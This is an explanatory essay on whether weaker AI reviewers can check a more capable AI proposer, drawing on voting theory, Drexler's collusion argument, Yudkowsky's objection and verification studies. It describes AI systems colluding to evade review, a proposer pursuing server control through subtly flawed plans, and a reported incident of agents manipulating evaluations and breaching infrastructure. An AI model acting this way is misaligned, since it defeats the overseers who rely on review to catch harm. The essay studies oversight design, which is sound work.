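# Deference by weaker AI reviewers to the most capable system in joint decisions

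## Joint decisions and unequal reviewers

A joint decision among AI systems takes effect only if several of them vote for it or approve it. Some researchers hope to keep powerful AI in check this way, because no system could then act alone. The arrangement is easy to picture when the systems are about equally capable, but it is less clear what it achieves when one is far more capable than the rest.

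Suppose a company lets four AI systems run its data centre. The most capable one proposes replacing the software that controls access to every server, and attaches a forty-page justification. The three weaker systems must each approve the plan, and all three do. The managers won't read the justification, but they see that all four systems agree. How much should the three approvals reassure them?

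### What an approval is worth

The *proposer* is the system that puts forward the plan, and a *reviewer* is a system that can approve, reject or vote on it. The *capability gap* is the difference in their general ability, as measured by benchmark scores or ratings. A reviewer's *detection rate*, d, is the share of bad proposals it rejects, and its *false alarm rate*, f, is the share of good proposals it rejects.

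A good proposal therefore wins approval with probability 1 − f, and a bad one with probability 1 − d. By Bayes' rule, an approval multiplies the odds that the proposal is good by

(1 − f) / (1 − d).

Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of the proposer's plans are good, so the odds that a plan is good are 9 to 1 before review. If a reviewer rejects 80% of bad plans and 10% of good ones, its approval multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and cuts the chance that the plan is bad from 10% to about 2.4%. If the reviewer instead rejects 12% of bad plans and 10% of good ones, its approval multiplies the odds by about 1.02, and the chance of a bad plan is still about 9.8%.

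Approval is a *formality* when this factor is close to 1. A bad proposal is then almost as likely to be approved as a good one, so the managers learn almost nothing from an approval. They can't detect this problem by counting rejections. A reviewer that rejects half of all plans at random looks strict, but its approval is a formality. One that approves 95% of plans may still be an excellent check on a proposer that seldom errs. A reviewer's detection rate can also depend on which system made the proposal. It may catch most of the mistakes of systems like itself but miss those of a stronger system, if the stronger system's mistakes are subtler.

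Three approvals can be much stronger evidence than one if the reviewers make their errors independently. With three reviewers of the better sort, each approval then multiplies the odds that the plan is good by 4.5, and the chance that it is bad drops to roughly one in 800. But if the reviewers all miss the same bad plans and reject the same good ones, the second and third approvals add nothing.

A low detection rate need not come from a capability gap. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), approval becomes "largely formal" when the reviewer lacks usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, or the authority or practical means to stop what it objects to. That passage concerns human reviewers, but an AI reviewer with two seconds and no access to the server logs is in the same position, however capable it is. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built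 on language models, similarly distinguishes ceremonial sign-off from substantive review. According to its literature survey, review usually becomes ceremonial because reviewers are overloaded or because the output is so fluent that they don't question it.

### Deference, agreement and collusion

Suppose now that the access-control plan has a serious flaw and all three reviewers still approve it. Several quite different things could have happened.

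A reviewer may have *deferred*, which means that it adopted the proposer's judgment because of who the proposer is, without checking the reasons. Hiding the proposer's name can test for this. If the reviewer would have rejected the same plan from an unknown source, it approved the plan because of the proposer's rank. A reviewer that agrees on the merits has gone through the reasons and would approve the plan from anyone. It can still be wrong, either because it was unable to see the flaw or because it accepted a clever argument that explained the flaw away.

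In *collusion*, a reviewer approves a plan because it expects to gain from it or has an understanding with the proposer, and it may have seen the flaw. Hiding the proposer's name is a sensible remedy for deference but does little against collusion, since two systems with an understanding may recognise each other without names. Making a reviewer more capable helps if it missed the flaw, but may do harm if it is colluding.

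Reviewers can also make the same mistakes without deferring or colluding. Törnberg (2026) points out in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that nominally independent agents may share underlying models, training data and systematic errors, so their agreement may be little evidence that they are right. He recommends drawing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each assessment before the reviewers see one another's.

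### Where the idea comes from

As AI agents carry out longer and more complex chains of action, people can no longer approve each step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* therefore lists AI-assisted oversight among the forms that human oversight will have to take. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) defines the research field of scalable oversight as the study of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system.

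Several designs borrow from constitutions and offices. In *AgentCity* (2026), AI agents fill three branches that constrain one another. The legislators see performance data but not the internal state of the agents doing the work. The executors see their contracts but not the deliberations behind them, and the adjudicators see the audit trail and the votes but cannot command anyone. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) copies the separation of duties in human institutions and enforces it by controlling what each agent can read. Its developers tested this arrangement on 474 small writing and curation tasks, aiming to get reliable collective behaviour from individually unreliable components. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) applies James Madison's constitutional thinking on a larger scale, to the balance of power among AI, people, states and enterprises. These designs assign the power to check others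 by role, but an agent with the right to object must still notice when there is something to object to.

The idea dates back to at least the 1980s, when Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, wrote in his book *Engines of Creation* that AI systems could control other AI systems, as institutions already control other institutions. He recalls that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, urged him around 1990 to publish a fuller version. That version appeared in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Drexler adapted it in 2025 as *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

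Drexler's argument is that people can get trustworthy results from a set of systems without trusting any one of them. Competing models propose plans and criticise each other's. Humans choose among the plans, with advice from further systems that compete to find problems. Specialised agents carry out the chosen plan in increments, and other systems monitor them and report to humans. The standard worry is that the systems will band together and deceive everyone. Drexler replies that collusion is hard work and that designers control most of what makes it easy or difficult:

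| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion |
| --- | --- |
| Few systems | Many systems |
| The plot succeeds even if some refuse to join | One refusal ruins the plot |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims |
| Any two systems can communicate | Information moves through a few fixed channels |
| Repeated decisions with visible actions | Single decisions, little visibility |
| All the systems know their common situation | They lack that shared knowledge |

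He adds that a sensible engineer would choose most of the right-hand column anyway, since diverse proposers and critics also give better answers. Drexler stressed in an Alignment Forum discussion that none of this assumes any limit on the systems' intelligence.

The data centre does not fit neatly into this table. It has only four systems, and they deal with one another every day, which makes collusion easier. Requiring all three reviewers to approve makes collusion harder, because one honest reviewer can then stop a bad plan, whereas two corrupt reviewers could pass it under a majority vote. But Drexler's argument addresses collusion, and the critics he describes are themselves superintelligent. A less capable reviewer could be honest and still fail to stop a deception because it never noticed it.

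The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Drexler co-founded, makes the political version of the case in *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, a chapter of its book *Gaming the Future*. The chapter argues that the framers of the US Constitution could not rely on officials having good aims, so they gave each official the least power the job required and set institutions against one another, accepting slower government to avoid tyranny. A society of humans and AI systems could work likewise, with agents that "hold each other in check", but only if each entity is a small player among many. If one grows until the rest of the world together is not much bigger, the expectation of voluntary dealing that holds the system together can collapse. The constitutional analogy therefore assumes rough equality, at least of power, and the chapter warns against the case of a single system that outclasses its reviewers.

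### The objection that the strong will act as one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI alignment field and one of its most pessimistic members, rejects this approach entirely for very capable systems. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity. He argues that the natural equilibrium is for the twenty to cooperate with each other and leave humanity out, because humans cannot reason reliably about the code of such systems and so cannot join their agreements.

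In his example, one system designs nanotechnology and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while another reviews the designs and secretly wants paperclips. The designer can commit to giving half the universe to any reviewer that approves its design, even without knowing what the reviewer wants. If the reviewer can verify that commitment, both do better if the reviewer approves. Opposed goals are one of Drexler's main safeguards, but they do not prevent this deal, because each side prefers half the universe to nothing.

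No one has observed a bargain of this kind, which depends on systems that can verify each other's commitments from their code, but AI agents have coordinated in simpler ways. Törnberg describes an incident of July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations, meant to work in isolation, found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They organised efforts to manipulate their evaluations, and about 700 of them joined an intrusion into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn about the evaluation system. Nobody had given these agents opposed aims or set them to review each other, so the incident doesn't test Drexler's full list, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the row about communication.

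Yudkowsky's bargain requires a checker that can verify the designer's commitment, and he says human-level minds cannot do this. A reviewer far less capable than the proposer could not take part either, so the gap that makes it easy to fool also keeps it out of the bargain. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares question whether monitors can be smart enough to understand every trick yet dumb enough that nobody need fear their betrayal. They doubt that adding more systems will help anyone who cannot get good work out of one.

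Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a formal right of approval would last. Another page of the supplement, *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, describes a city whose laws require its human residents to obey decisions made by mice. They predict that the humans would soon hold almost all the real power, though they do not claim to know how or when. The analogy is persuasive when the gap in ability is that wide, but it gives little guidance about the more pressing case of a reviewer one model generation behind the proposer.

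### The claim that checks need rough equals

The strongest version of the claim is that a joint decision restrains its most capable member only while the reviewers are roughly that member's equals. As the gap widens, the reviewers catch fewer of its errors, find its arguments harder to resist, have more reason to defer to its record, and fall further behind its pace. Adding reviewers or procedures does not solve the problem, because the same gap weakens all of them.

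The most developed support for that last step comes from *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) by Tony Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI. Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed a "cognitive comparability" between governors and governed. John Rawls required that political power rest on reasons that citizens can follow. Philip Pettit held that people are free only if they can contest those who hold power over them, which requires being able to tell when an interference is arbitrary. Joseph Raz required less, holding that an authority can be legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do, even when they cannot understand its reasoning. But they must still be able to judge its record, and Rost notes that a much more capable agent could anticipate and shape the measures they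 use to judge it.

Central banks are his example of a healthy case. Outsiders can see what the bank does, the bank must justify itself to a legislature, and politicians can replace its leaders. When one of these accountability checks is weak, the others can still work. A bank that is unclear about its reasoning may still have to answer hard questions, and its governor may still lose the job. The others can work because legislators and their staff economists can judge for themselves whether inflation is on target. Without that ability, they could not interpret what the bank publishes or assess its answers, and they would have no good basis for dismissing anyone. All three checks would fail together because each depends on the ability to evaluate the bank.

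The data centre's managers might likewise require an audit log and a written explanation as well as the three approvals, and let the reviewers suspend a plan halfway. If the reviewers cannot judge the plan, these measures add little separate protection. A cap on how many servers any one plan may touch works whether or not anyone understands the plan, but Rost worries that a sufficiently capable agent might get around such limits.

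His argument does not settle the matter for AI reviewers. He analyses a single superintelligent agent with authority over humans, assumes that it at least tries to fulfil its mandate, and says that several systems checking one another may deserve separate treatment. He even suggests that any workable proposal would need such mutual checks. He also calls a gap "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the agent well enough to keep the checks working, so the claim that checks fail beyond that point is close to true by definition. How large the gap must be for this to happen still has to be measured.

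The opposite claim is that checking can be far easier than producing, so a reviewer much less capable than the proposer may still do its job. Cook (2024) gives the standard example in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*: recovering two 1000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but anyone given the primes can confirm them in a split second. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) reports a looser version of this asymmetry in language models, which often verify outputs more reliably than they generate them. That is encouraging, but a model that checks better than it writes can still miss the errors of a much stronger model.

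Checking a solution is not always easier than producing one. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* points out that writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no general method can decide, for every program, whether it stops. Factoring makes checking look easy because it belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists define by how easy their solutions are to check.

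A reviewer can sometimes avoid the counterexample by rejecting any program that comes without a proof that it stops. This shifts the hard work to the proposer, and formal proof checking relies on it. But there is no comparable proof that replacing the access-control software will leave the company better off. Much of the disagreement over unequal reviewers is about how many important decisions are like factoring rather than like the forty-page plan.

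## When a group should follow its ablest member

A reviewer that must vote on a forty-page plan it cannot verify may be most accurate if it votes with the proposer. If the proposer is right far more often than any other member, overruling it will usually turn a good decision into a bad one. The mathematics of group decisions shows how much more accurate the proposer must be for this to hold. The argument also assumes that the proposer shares the group's aims, which a reviewer meant to act as a check must not take for granted.

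### Weighing votes by accuracy

The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush studied how a group should combine unequal judgments in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). One of their examples is a firm run by the heads of its production, marketing and personnel departments. All three want the same thing for the firm, but they differ in how well they can tell which course of action will achieve it. *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* lists the conditions for the result: two symmetric options, known abilities, identical preferences and independent votes. If a member is right with probability p, the rule most likely to pick the better option gives that member's vote the weight

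ln(p / (1 − p)).

The group adds up the weights on each side and chooses the heavier side.

This follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose the two options start out equally likely to be better. A member who is right 95% of the time is 19 times as likely to vote for an option if it is better than if it is worse, so that vote multiplies the odds in its favour by 19. Each independent vote multiplies the odds in this way, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Berend and Sapir's *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability* gives both the multiplicative and additive forms of the rule.

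If one member is right 95% of the time and several others are each right 65% of the time, the strong member has weight 2.94 and each weaker one has 0.62. Outvoting the strong member takes five weaker ones, with a combined weight of 3.10, because four have only 2.48. If the strong member is right 99% of the time, its weight is 4.60 and eight weaker members are needed to outvote it.

In a group of one strong and four weaker members, the best rule is to follow the strong member, which gives the right answer 95% of the time. A simple majority vote among the five is right only about 86% of the time, so it makes nearly three times as many mistakes. Adding a fifth weaker member hardly helps. The best rule is then to follow the strong member unless all five others disagree with it, which raises accuracy from 95% to 95.08%. Even when all five disagree, the chance that they are right is only about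 54%.

A member who is right half the time gets no weight, and one who is right less often gets negative weight, so their vote counts for the other side. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) notes that such weights are mathematically optimal but can be problematic in real life. A group also needs to know its members' abilities, and *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) points out that the original result does not cover abilities that have to be estimated. The estimate matters a good deal near the top of the scale. A group that credits its strongest member with 99% accuracy will let it overrule seven weaker members together, but if its true accuracy is 90%, four of them should be enough to overrule it.

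### When the errors are not independent

*Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) notes that each of these weights depends only on that member's own accuracy. This is true only if the votes are independent. Suppose the five weaker members usually judge separately, but in one decision out of a hundred they all repeat a single judgment, perhaps because they run on the same underlying model. That shared judgment is also right 65% of the time. When the five unanimously oppose the strong member, their votes multiply the odds in their favour by about 14, instead of the 22 that five independent votes would give. The strong member's vote still multiplies the odds in its own favour by 19, so the group should now follow it.

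If the reviewers repeat a shared judgment in one decision out of ten, the factor drops to about 4.3. Adding more reviewers of the same kind then lowers the factor further. It is only about 2.2 when ten of them all agree, because ten mediocre reviewers seldom do so unless they are repeating one another.

Reviewers can also share errors with the proposer. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, yet someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from theirs. Goldman shows with Bayes' rule that partial copying can have the same result. Whether a follower agrees with the guru 80% of the time or 40%, the agreement adds no evidence if the follower is just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when he is right. For a reviewer, this means that the detection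 rate equals the false alarm rate, and approval gives no information about whether the proposal is sound.

Goldman describes two ways a second opinion can add something. The second person may have reached the belief by a separate route, as an independent eyewitness does. Or they may have started from the first person's reasons, looked for objections the first person had never considered, and found that those objections failed. A reviewer reading the proposer's justification has to work in the second way, unless it has evidence of its own.

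In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that non-independent opinions are not always worthless and that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. A deferential reviewer could be informative in at least one way. If it defers only to systems it has good grounds to trust, its deference is evidence about the proposer, though not about the plan itself. Managers who already know the proposer's record would gain little from that evidence.

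### When two heads are worse than one

Adding a member never makes the weighted rule less accurate, since the rule can give a poor judge a small weight. Adding a member can make a real group less accurate, and *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010) identifies one reason. Pairs of people saw two very brief displays of striped patches and decided which contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. Each person first answered alone, and if the two disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint answer.

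The researchers measured each person's *sensitivity*, s, which describes how sharply the person's answers improve as the difference in contrast grows. They then compared four accounts of what a pair might do:

| What the pair does | Joint sensitivity | Equal partners | Weaker has half | Weaker has a fifth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tosses a coin when they disagree | (s₁ + s₂)/2 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
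| Learns who is better and follows that person | the larger of s₁ and s₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shares how confident each is | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 | 1.41 | 1.06 | 0.85 |
| Shares what each saw and how reliable it is | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 1.41 | 1.12 | 1.02 |

The last three columns give the pair's sensitivity as a multiple of the better partner's, so a figure below 1 means the better partner would have done better alone.

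The formula for sharing confidence has a simple origin. Each person's impression consists of a signal and some random noise, and confidence is the impression measured in units of that person's own noise. When the two add their confidences, the signals add up to s₁ + s₂, while two independent units of noise combine to √2. If s₂ is the stronger partner's sensitivity, the pair beats that partner only when

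(s₁ + s₂)/√2 > s₂, which means s₁/s₂ > √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41.

If the weaker partner has less than about 41% of the stronger one's sensitivity, the pair does worse than the stronger partner would alone, even if both report their confidence honestly and accurately. The weaker partner is sometimes confident on poor evidence, and the pair gives that confidence the same weight as the stronger partner's.

In the first experiment, 15 pairs of roughly similar ability did better together than their better member did alone. In the second, with 11 pairs, the researchers secretly added noise to one person's display in some trials. When the noise made the partners unequal, the pairs no longer beat their better member, and most pairs with an ability ratio below 0.4 did worse. The results fitted the confidence formula and were clearly worse than the pairs could have achieved by sharing both what they saw and how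 reliable it was. Two further experiments tested talking and feedback separately. Pairs that could talk but never learned the correct answers still beat their better member, while pairs that could exchange only their answers did not, even though they later heard which was correct.

Bahrami and colleagues conclude that when two people differ greatly in sensitivity, they should rely entirely on the more sensitive one. That advice depends on what the pair can communicate. In the last row of the table, the weaker partner always helps a little because the pair can give weak evidence less weight without discarding it. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* explains that people seem to communicate an impression and its reliability as a single ratio, so the listener cannot recover either. An AI reviewer that reports being "90% sure" has the same limitation. A more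 useful report would state which line of the plan the reviewer flags and how often such flags have turned out to be justified. The figure of 0.41 comes from a task about contrast in brief displays, so it does not show how large a gap AI reviewers can tolerate.

People also misjudge how much weight an unequal partner deserves. Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, ran a similar task with 98 men in Denmark, Iran and China. Each pair completed 256 trials, and when the two disagreed, a randomly chosen partner made the final decision. According to Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015), the better partners were right about 70% of the time but gave way in more than 40% of disagreements, while the weaker partners gave way in only about half. A better partner who knew only these averages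 would do best never to yield, although the article suggests yielding 30% of the time. Yielding to a weaker partner makes sense only when something about that trial favours their answer, such as an unusually confident report.

The bias persisted when the researchers showed participants how well each was doing, when they widened the gap between participants, and when they paid for correct answers. Bahrami, the senior researcher, suggests that people may share decisions to share the blame or to avoid excluding anyone. *Making better decisions in groups* adds that members of small groups tend to match one another's expressed confidence, which makes differences in ability harder to see. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of AI models also dilute the view of a member identified as the expert.

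### Replacing one's own judgment or adding to it

Philosophers disagree about whether someone who recognises a better judge should stop relying on their own reasons altogether. Joseph Raz argued that an authority's directive should replace a person's own reasons for acting. Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. On this view, called *preemption*, the fact that an expert believes something replaces a layperson's own reasons for or against believing it.

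Raz's main argument concerns track records. Suppose a reviewer is right 65% of the time and the proposer 95%, with independent errors. If the reviewer always adopts the proposer's answer, it is also right 95% of the time. If it keeps its own answer in one disagreement out of five, chosen without special insight, its accuracy falls to 89%, because the proposer is probably right when the two disagree.

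Jennifer Lackey and others object that expert testimony is one piece of evidence among others, even if a very strong one. In a standard example, a doctor with an excellent record tells a patient to take 4,000 pills every hour. The patient should refuse, but preemption seems to leave no reason for refusing. Defenders answer that the patient can stop treating the doctor as an authority on this question. The patient may be 99% sure that the doctor knows best, but is surely even more certain that they should not take 4,000 pills. This reply preserves preemption but weakens it, since the patient now uses their own view of the treatment to decide whether to defer. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) rejects preemption as a "Hobbesian approach" with problematic results. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) examines what duties people would still have towards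 those who know better if preemption is wrong.

For a yes-or-no vote, the two views often lead to the same decision. Someone who weighs all the evidence will still vote with an expert who is 95% accurate if their own opinion deserves a weight of only 0.62. The difference matters when the weaker party knows something the expert does not. For example, a reviewer might know that the hospital whose records are on the company's servers is migrating its database on the night of the planned replacement. Ideally, the reviewer would tell the proposer and ask again. If the proposer has already considered the fact, counting it a second time makes the reviewer less accurate, and a much weaker reviewer may not be able to tell whether the proposer has considered it. A policy of deferring unless the expert is clearly wrong has the same problem. It improves on the expert only if the reviewer is right more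 than half the times it overrides the expert.

All this assumes that the reviewer knows who the better judge is. Goldman asks how a novice could justifiably choose between two experts who disagree, and considers five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that the experts give, including how well each answers the other;
- whether further experts agree;
- what other experts and institutions think of their competence;
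- their interests and biases;
- their past record.

Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls *esoteric* statements, whose truth a novice cannot assess. The novice can still notice that one of two experts answers every objection and the other does not, and may reasonably take this as a sign of greater expertise. But Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may reflect practice in debating. He thinks an expert's past record may be the best evidence, because a statement can be esoteric when the expert makes it and easy to check later. Few people can calculate whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens.

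The record of a system that runs a data centre can only partly be checked against later events. If the system predicts that a change will cut power use by 8%, the reviewers can check the next electricity bill. But if it wrongly says that a new access system contains no hidden way in, the error may never come to light. An excellent record on power use would therefore give the reviewers little evidence about the access system. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic than Goldman, and doubts that novices reliably reach better-justified judgments by assessing the experts.

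Interests can bias even an able reviewer. Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. The companies' researchers may have known just as much about the drugs, so a novice who ranked the studies by the researchers' expertise would have missed the possible bias from funding.

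The member who knows best is also not necessarily the one who should decide. Rost cites the political philosopher David Estlund, who called the inference from superior knowledge to legitimate authority the "expert/boss fallacy." Daniel Viehoff reaches the same conclusion without doubting the expert's knowledge. The managers could accept that the proposer understands their servers better than they do, take its advice nearly every time, and still keep the authority to decide.

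### Why an accurate rule can be a poor check

Nitzan and Paroush's department heads all wanted the same outcome, so they agreed on what made a vote "right". A powerful system needs a check because it might pursue a different outcome from the managers. When it does, its vote is no longer evidence that an option is good for them, and its ability no longer justifies a large weight. If it would choose the harmful option 95% of the time in such matters, its correct weight is −2.94, and the managers should count its vote for the other side. They could do this only if they knew in which matters the system's aims differed from theirs.

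A system's average record can hide cases in which its aims differ from the managers'. Suppose the proposer makes 1,000 recommendations. In 990 it pursues the managers' aim and is right 96% of the time. In the other ten it pursues more control over the servers and recommends a harmful plan each time. Its overall accuracy is still 95%, so its weight is still 2.94. Three reviewers with weights of 0.62 each cannot stop any of the ten plans, even if all three recognise the harm and vote against them.

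Under this rule, the reviewers lose every vote in which they disagree with the proposer, so the proposer makes all of the group's nominally joint decisions. This is still the most accurate arrangement on average. If all 1,000 decisions matter equally, accepting ten bad ones is worthwhile because it avoids the many mistakes that the reviewers would make by interfering. It may not be worthwhile if one of the ten gives the proposer lasting control of the servers. A group that only wants to be right as often as possible can judge a rule by its average accuracy. That average is a poor test of a check on the proposer, because a check has to work in the rare cases where the proposer's aim differs from the group's, and those cases barely affect the average.

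### Which errors each rule lets through

Other voting rules give the reviewers real power but block some good plans. The table below compares three rules for one proposer and three reviewers who judge independently. The *weighted* rule passes a plan whenever it is more likely good than bad given the reviewers' votes, and is the most accurate rule for a proposer whose plans are good 95% of the time. Under the *majority* rule, a plan needs three of the four votes, so at least two reviewers must support the proposer. Under the *veto* rule, any one reviewer can block a plan. Each cell gives the share of bad plans that pass, followed by the share of good plans that the group blocks.

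| Rule | Reviewers right 65% of the time on good and bad plans alike | Detection rate 80%, false alarm rate 10% | Detection rate 12%, false alarm rate 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted | 100% / 0% | 49% / 0.1% | 100% / 0% |
| Majority | 28% / 28% | 10% / 3% | 96% / 3% |
| Veto | 4% / 73% | 0.8% / 27% | 68% / 27% |

When the reviewers are mediocre, their votes have no effect under the weighted rule, and every bad plan passes. A veto stops nearly all bad plans but also blocks almost three quarters of the good ones, which few companies would accept for routine work. The veto works much better with better reviewers. Under the weighted rule, however, even better reviewers can stop a plan only by rejecting it unanimously, because the proposer's record and one approval together outweigh two rejections. About half of the bad plans therefore still pass, even though each reviewer alone would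 catch four out of five.

The right choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Nitzan and Paroush show in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* that the best rule varies with the decision maker's preferences and biases as well as the advisers' competence. It can be a simple majority, the judgment of a single expert, a weighted vote, or a rule that requires more than a majority for one option. Suppose two reviewers who are right 65% of the time approve a plan and a third rejects it. Given these votes and the proposer's record, the odds that the plan is good are about 35 to 1. Letting the third reviewer block it makes sense only if accepting a bad plan is more than 35 times as harmful as rejecting a good one.

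That figure depends on the proposer's 95% record applying to this plan. If the plan would give the proposer control over the servers, the managers may decide that its record on other matters is no evidence about this one, and start from even odds that the plan is good. The same three votes then leave odds of less than 2 to 1, and the third reviewer should be able to block the plan if approving a bad plan would do even twice as much harm as rejecting a good one. So the managers might let the proposer's judgment prevail on cooling and scheduling, where its aims are unlikely to matter and mistakes are easy to reverse, but require unanimous approval for changes to access control.

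A veto protects only against harmful actions. If the servers urgently need a security patch and one reviewer wrongly blocks it, the servers stay exposed and the other reviewers can't overrule the block. A faulty or hostile reviewer could halt the data centre this way. A veto also doesn't help if the proposer does harm by failing to propose something. The figures in the table also assume that the reviewers' errors are independent. If three mediocre reviewers always reject the same plans, a veto passes 35% of bad plans instead of 4%.

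When any of the reviewers in the last column can veto a plan, 68% of bad plans and 73% of good ones still pass, so even unanimous approval is little evidence that a plan is good.

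## Errors a weaker reviewer cannot see

A reviewer that rejects only 12% of bad plans has a rejection rate only slightly lower than rates researchers have measured in competent language models. These models missed errors even though they could see the whole solution and were instructed to look for mistakes.

### How detection falls as the proposer improves

In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had each of 15 language models solve problems and judge the solutions of all 15. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. Twelve benchmarks supplied 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 exercises in logic and reading. Every problem had a known answer, but the judge received only the problem and one solution. It wrote out its reasoning and then gave a verdict of correct or incorrect.

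A strong model fails on fewer problems than a weak one, and those problems tend to be harder. To keep this from distorting the comparison, the researchers computed detection rates only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once. In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. In all three subject areas, nearly every judge showed a similar decline. Judges accepted correct solutions at a high rate, which rose slightly as the solvers improved.

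Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 come from the same developer, which may account for part of this particular drop. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* and found that checking helps less the more the judge's own solutions resemble the solver's. Better problem solvers were also more likely to accept wrong answers from models in their own family. But the decline that Zhou and colleagues found also appears with judges from other developers, so a shared developer cannot fully explain it.

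The researchers' explanation is that weak and strong models make different kinds of mistakes. A weak model may call a number even and treat it as odd three lines later, while a strong model may overlook a case at the start and then reason correctly from there. To test this, they had another model search 98,782 wrong solutions for contradictions, mistakes in basic arithmetic or facts, and missing final answers. Wrong solutions from stronger models had fewer of these flaws, which a judge can notice without being able to solve the problem.

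The plan to replace the data centre's access-control software could go wrong in the same way. Its inventory might leave out some old backup servers that still use the former login system. The timetable, the tests and the procedure for undoing the change are all based on that inventory, so they would omit the servers too, and a reviewer that compared the sections with one another would find no inconsistency.

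Omissions seem to be especially hard to spot. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) reports that AI judges passed 78–99% of solutions from which a necessary calculation had been deleted. Many of these verdicts may have been reasonable, because the judges had to say whether the answer followed, and a reader can often fill in a missing step. Still, the paper's explanation applies more widely. A judge can find a false claim on the page, but to notice a gap it must reconstruct the argument and see what was needed.

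### What such an approval is worth

Suppose 10% of proposals are bad and the reviewer approves 95% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, 900 are good and 855 of these pass. If the reviewer's detection rate is 0.68, 32 of the 100 bad proposals also pass and make up about 3.6% of the 887 approved. If the detection rate is 0.17, 83 bad proposals pass and make up about 8.8% of those approved. At this lower rate, approval in the second review raises the managers' confidence in a plan from 90% to only 91%.

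This comparison assumes that both proposers make bad proposals equally often, but a stronger one would normally make fewer. Suppose the weaker proposer is wrong 30% of the time and the stronger one 10%, and the reviewer catches 68% of the weaker one's errors. About 12.6% of the weaker proposer's approved proposals are then bad, compared with 8.8% of the stronger one's. The stronger system is still the better choice, but review has cut its lead from 20 percentage points to about four.

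Zhou and colleagues found that Gemma2-27B beat the smaller Gemma2-9B by 10.3 points on a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, but by only 2.5 points after GPT-4o had filtered both models' solutions. The managers could therefore use a less capable proposer for sensitive changes and lose little accuracy, because the reviewers would catch more of its mistakes.

All of these errors were unintentional. A proposer trying to get a harmful plan approved could choose a flaw that its reviewers were unlikely to notice, so they may detect deliberate sabotage even less often.

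Adding reviewers helps little if they all miss the same flaws. To model reviewers whose blind spots partly overlap, *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) gives each bad proposal its own chance of getting past a reviewer. When that chance is close to 1, further reviews do little to stop the proposal. The paper also concludes that reviewers should be tested on the proposer's own errors, because a reviewer can be excellent at finding planted mistakes and still miss the proposer's.

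AI judges on the same panel often make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine AI judges together were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), when fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that judging errors had a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 between a leading model and a weaker open one. A weaker reviewer may therefore add evidence that a second strong one would not, although mixing strong and weak judges did not always produce the most accurate majority vote.

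### When a better reviewer helps little

The obvious remedy is a more capable reviewer. Zhou and colleagues found that models that are better at solving problems are generally better at judging solutions. They scored judges by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the detection rate and the share of correct solutions accepted. Random guessing scores 0.5. On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the judge's own problem-solving ability.

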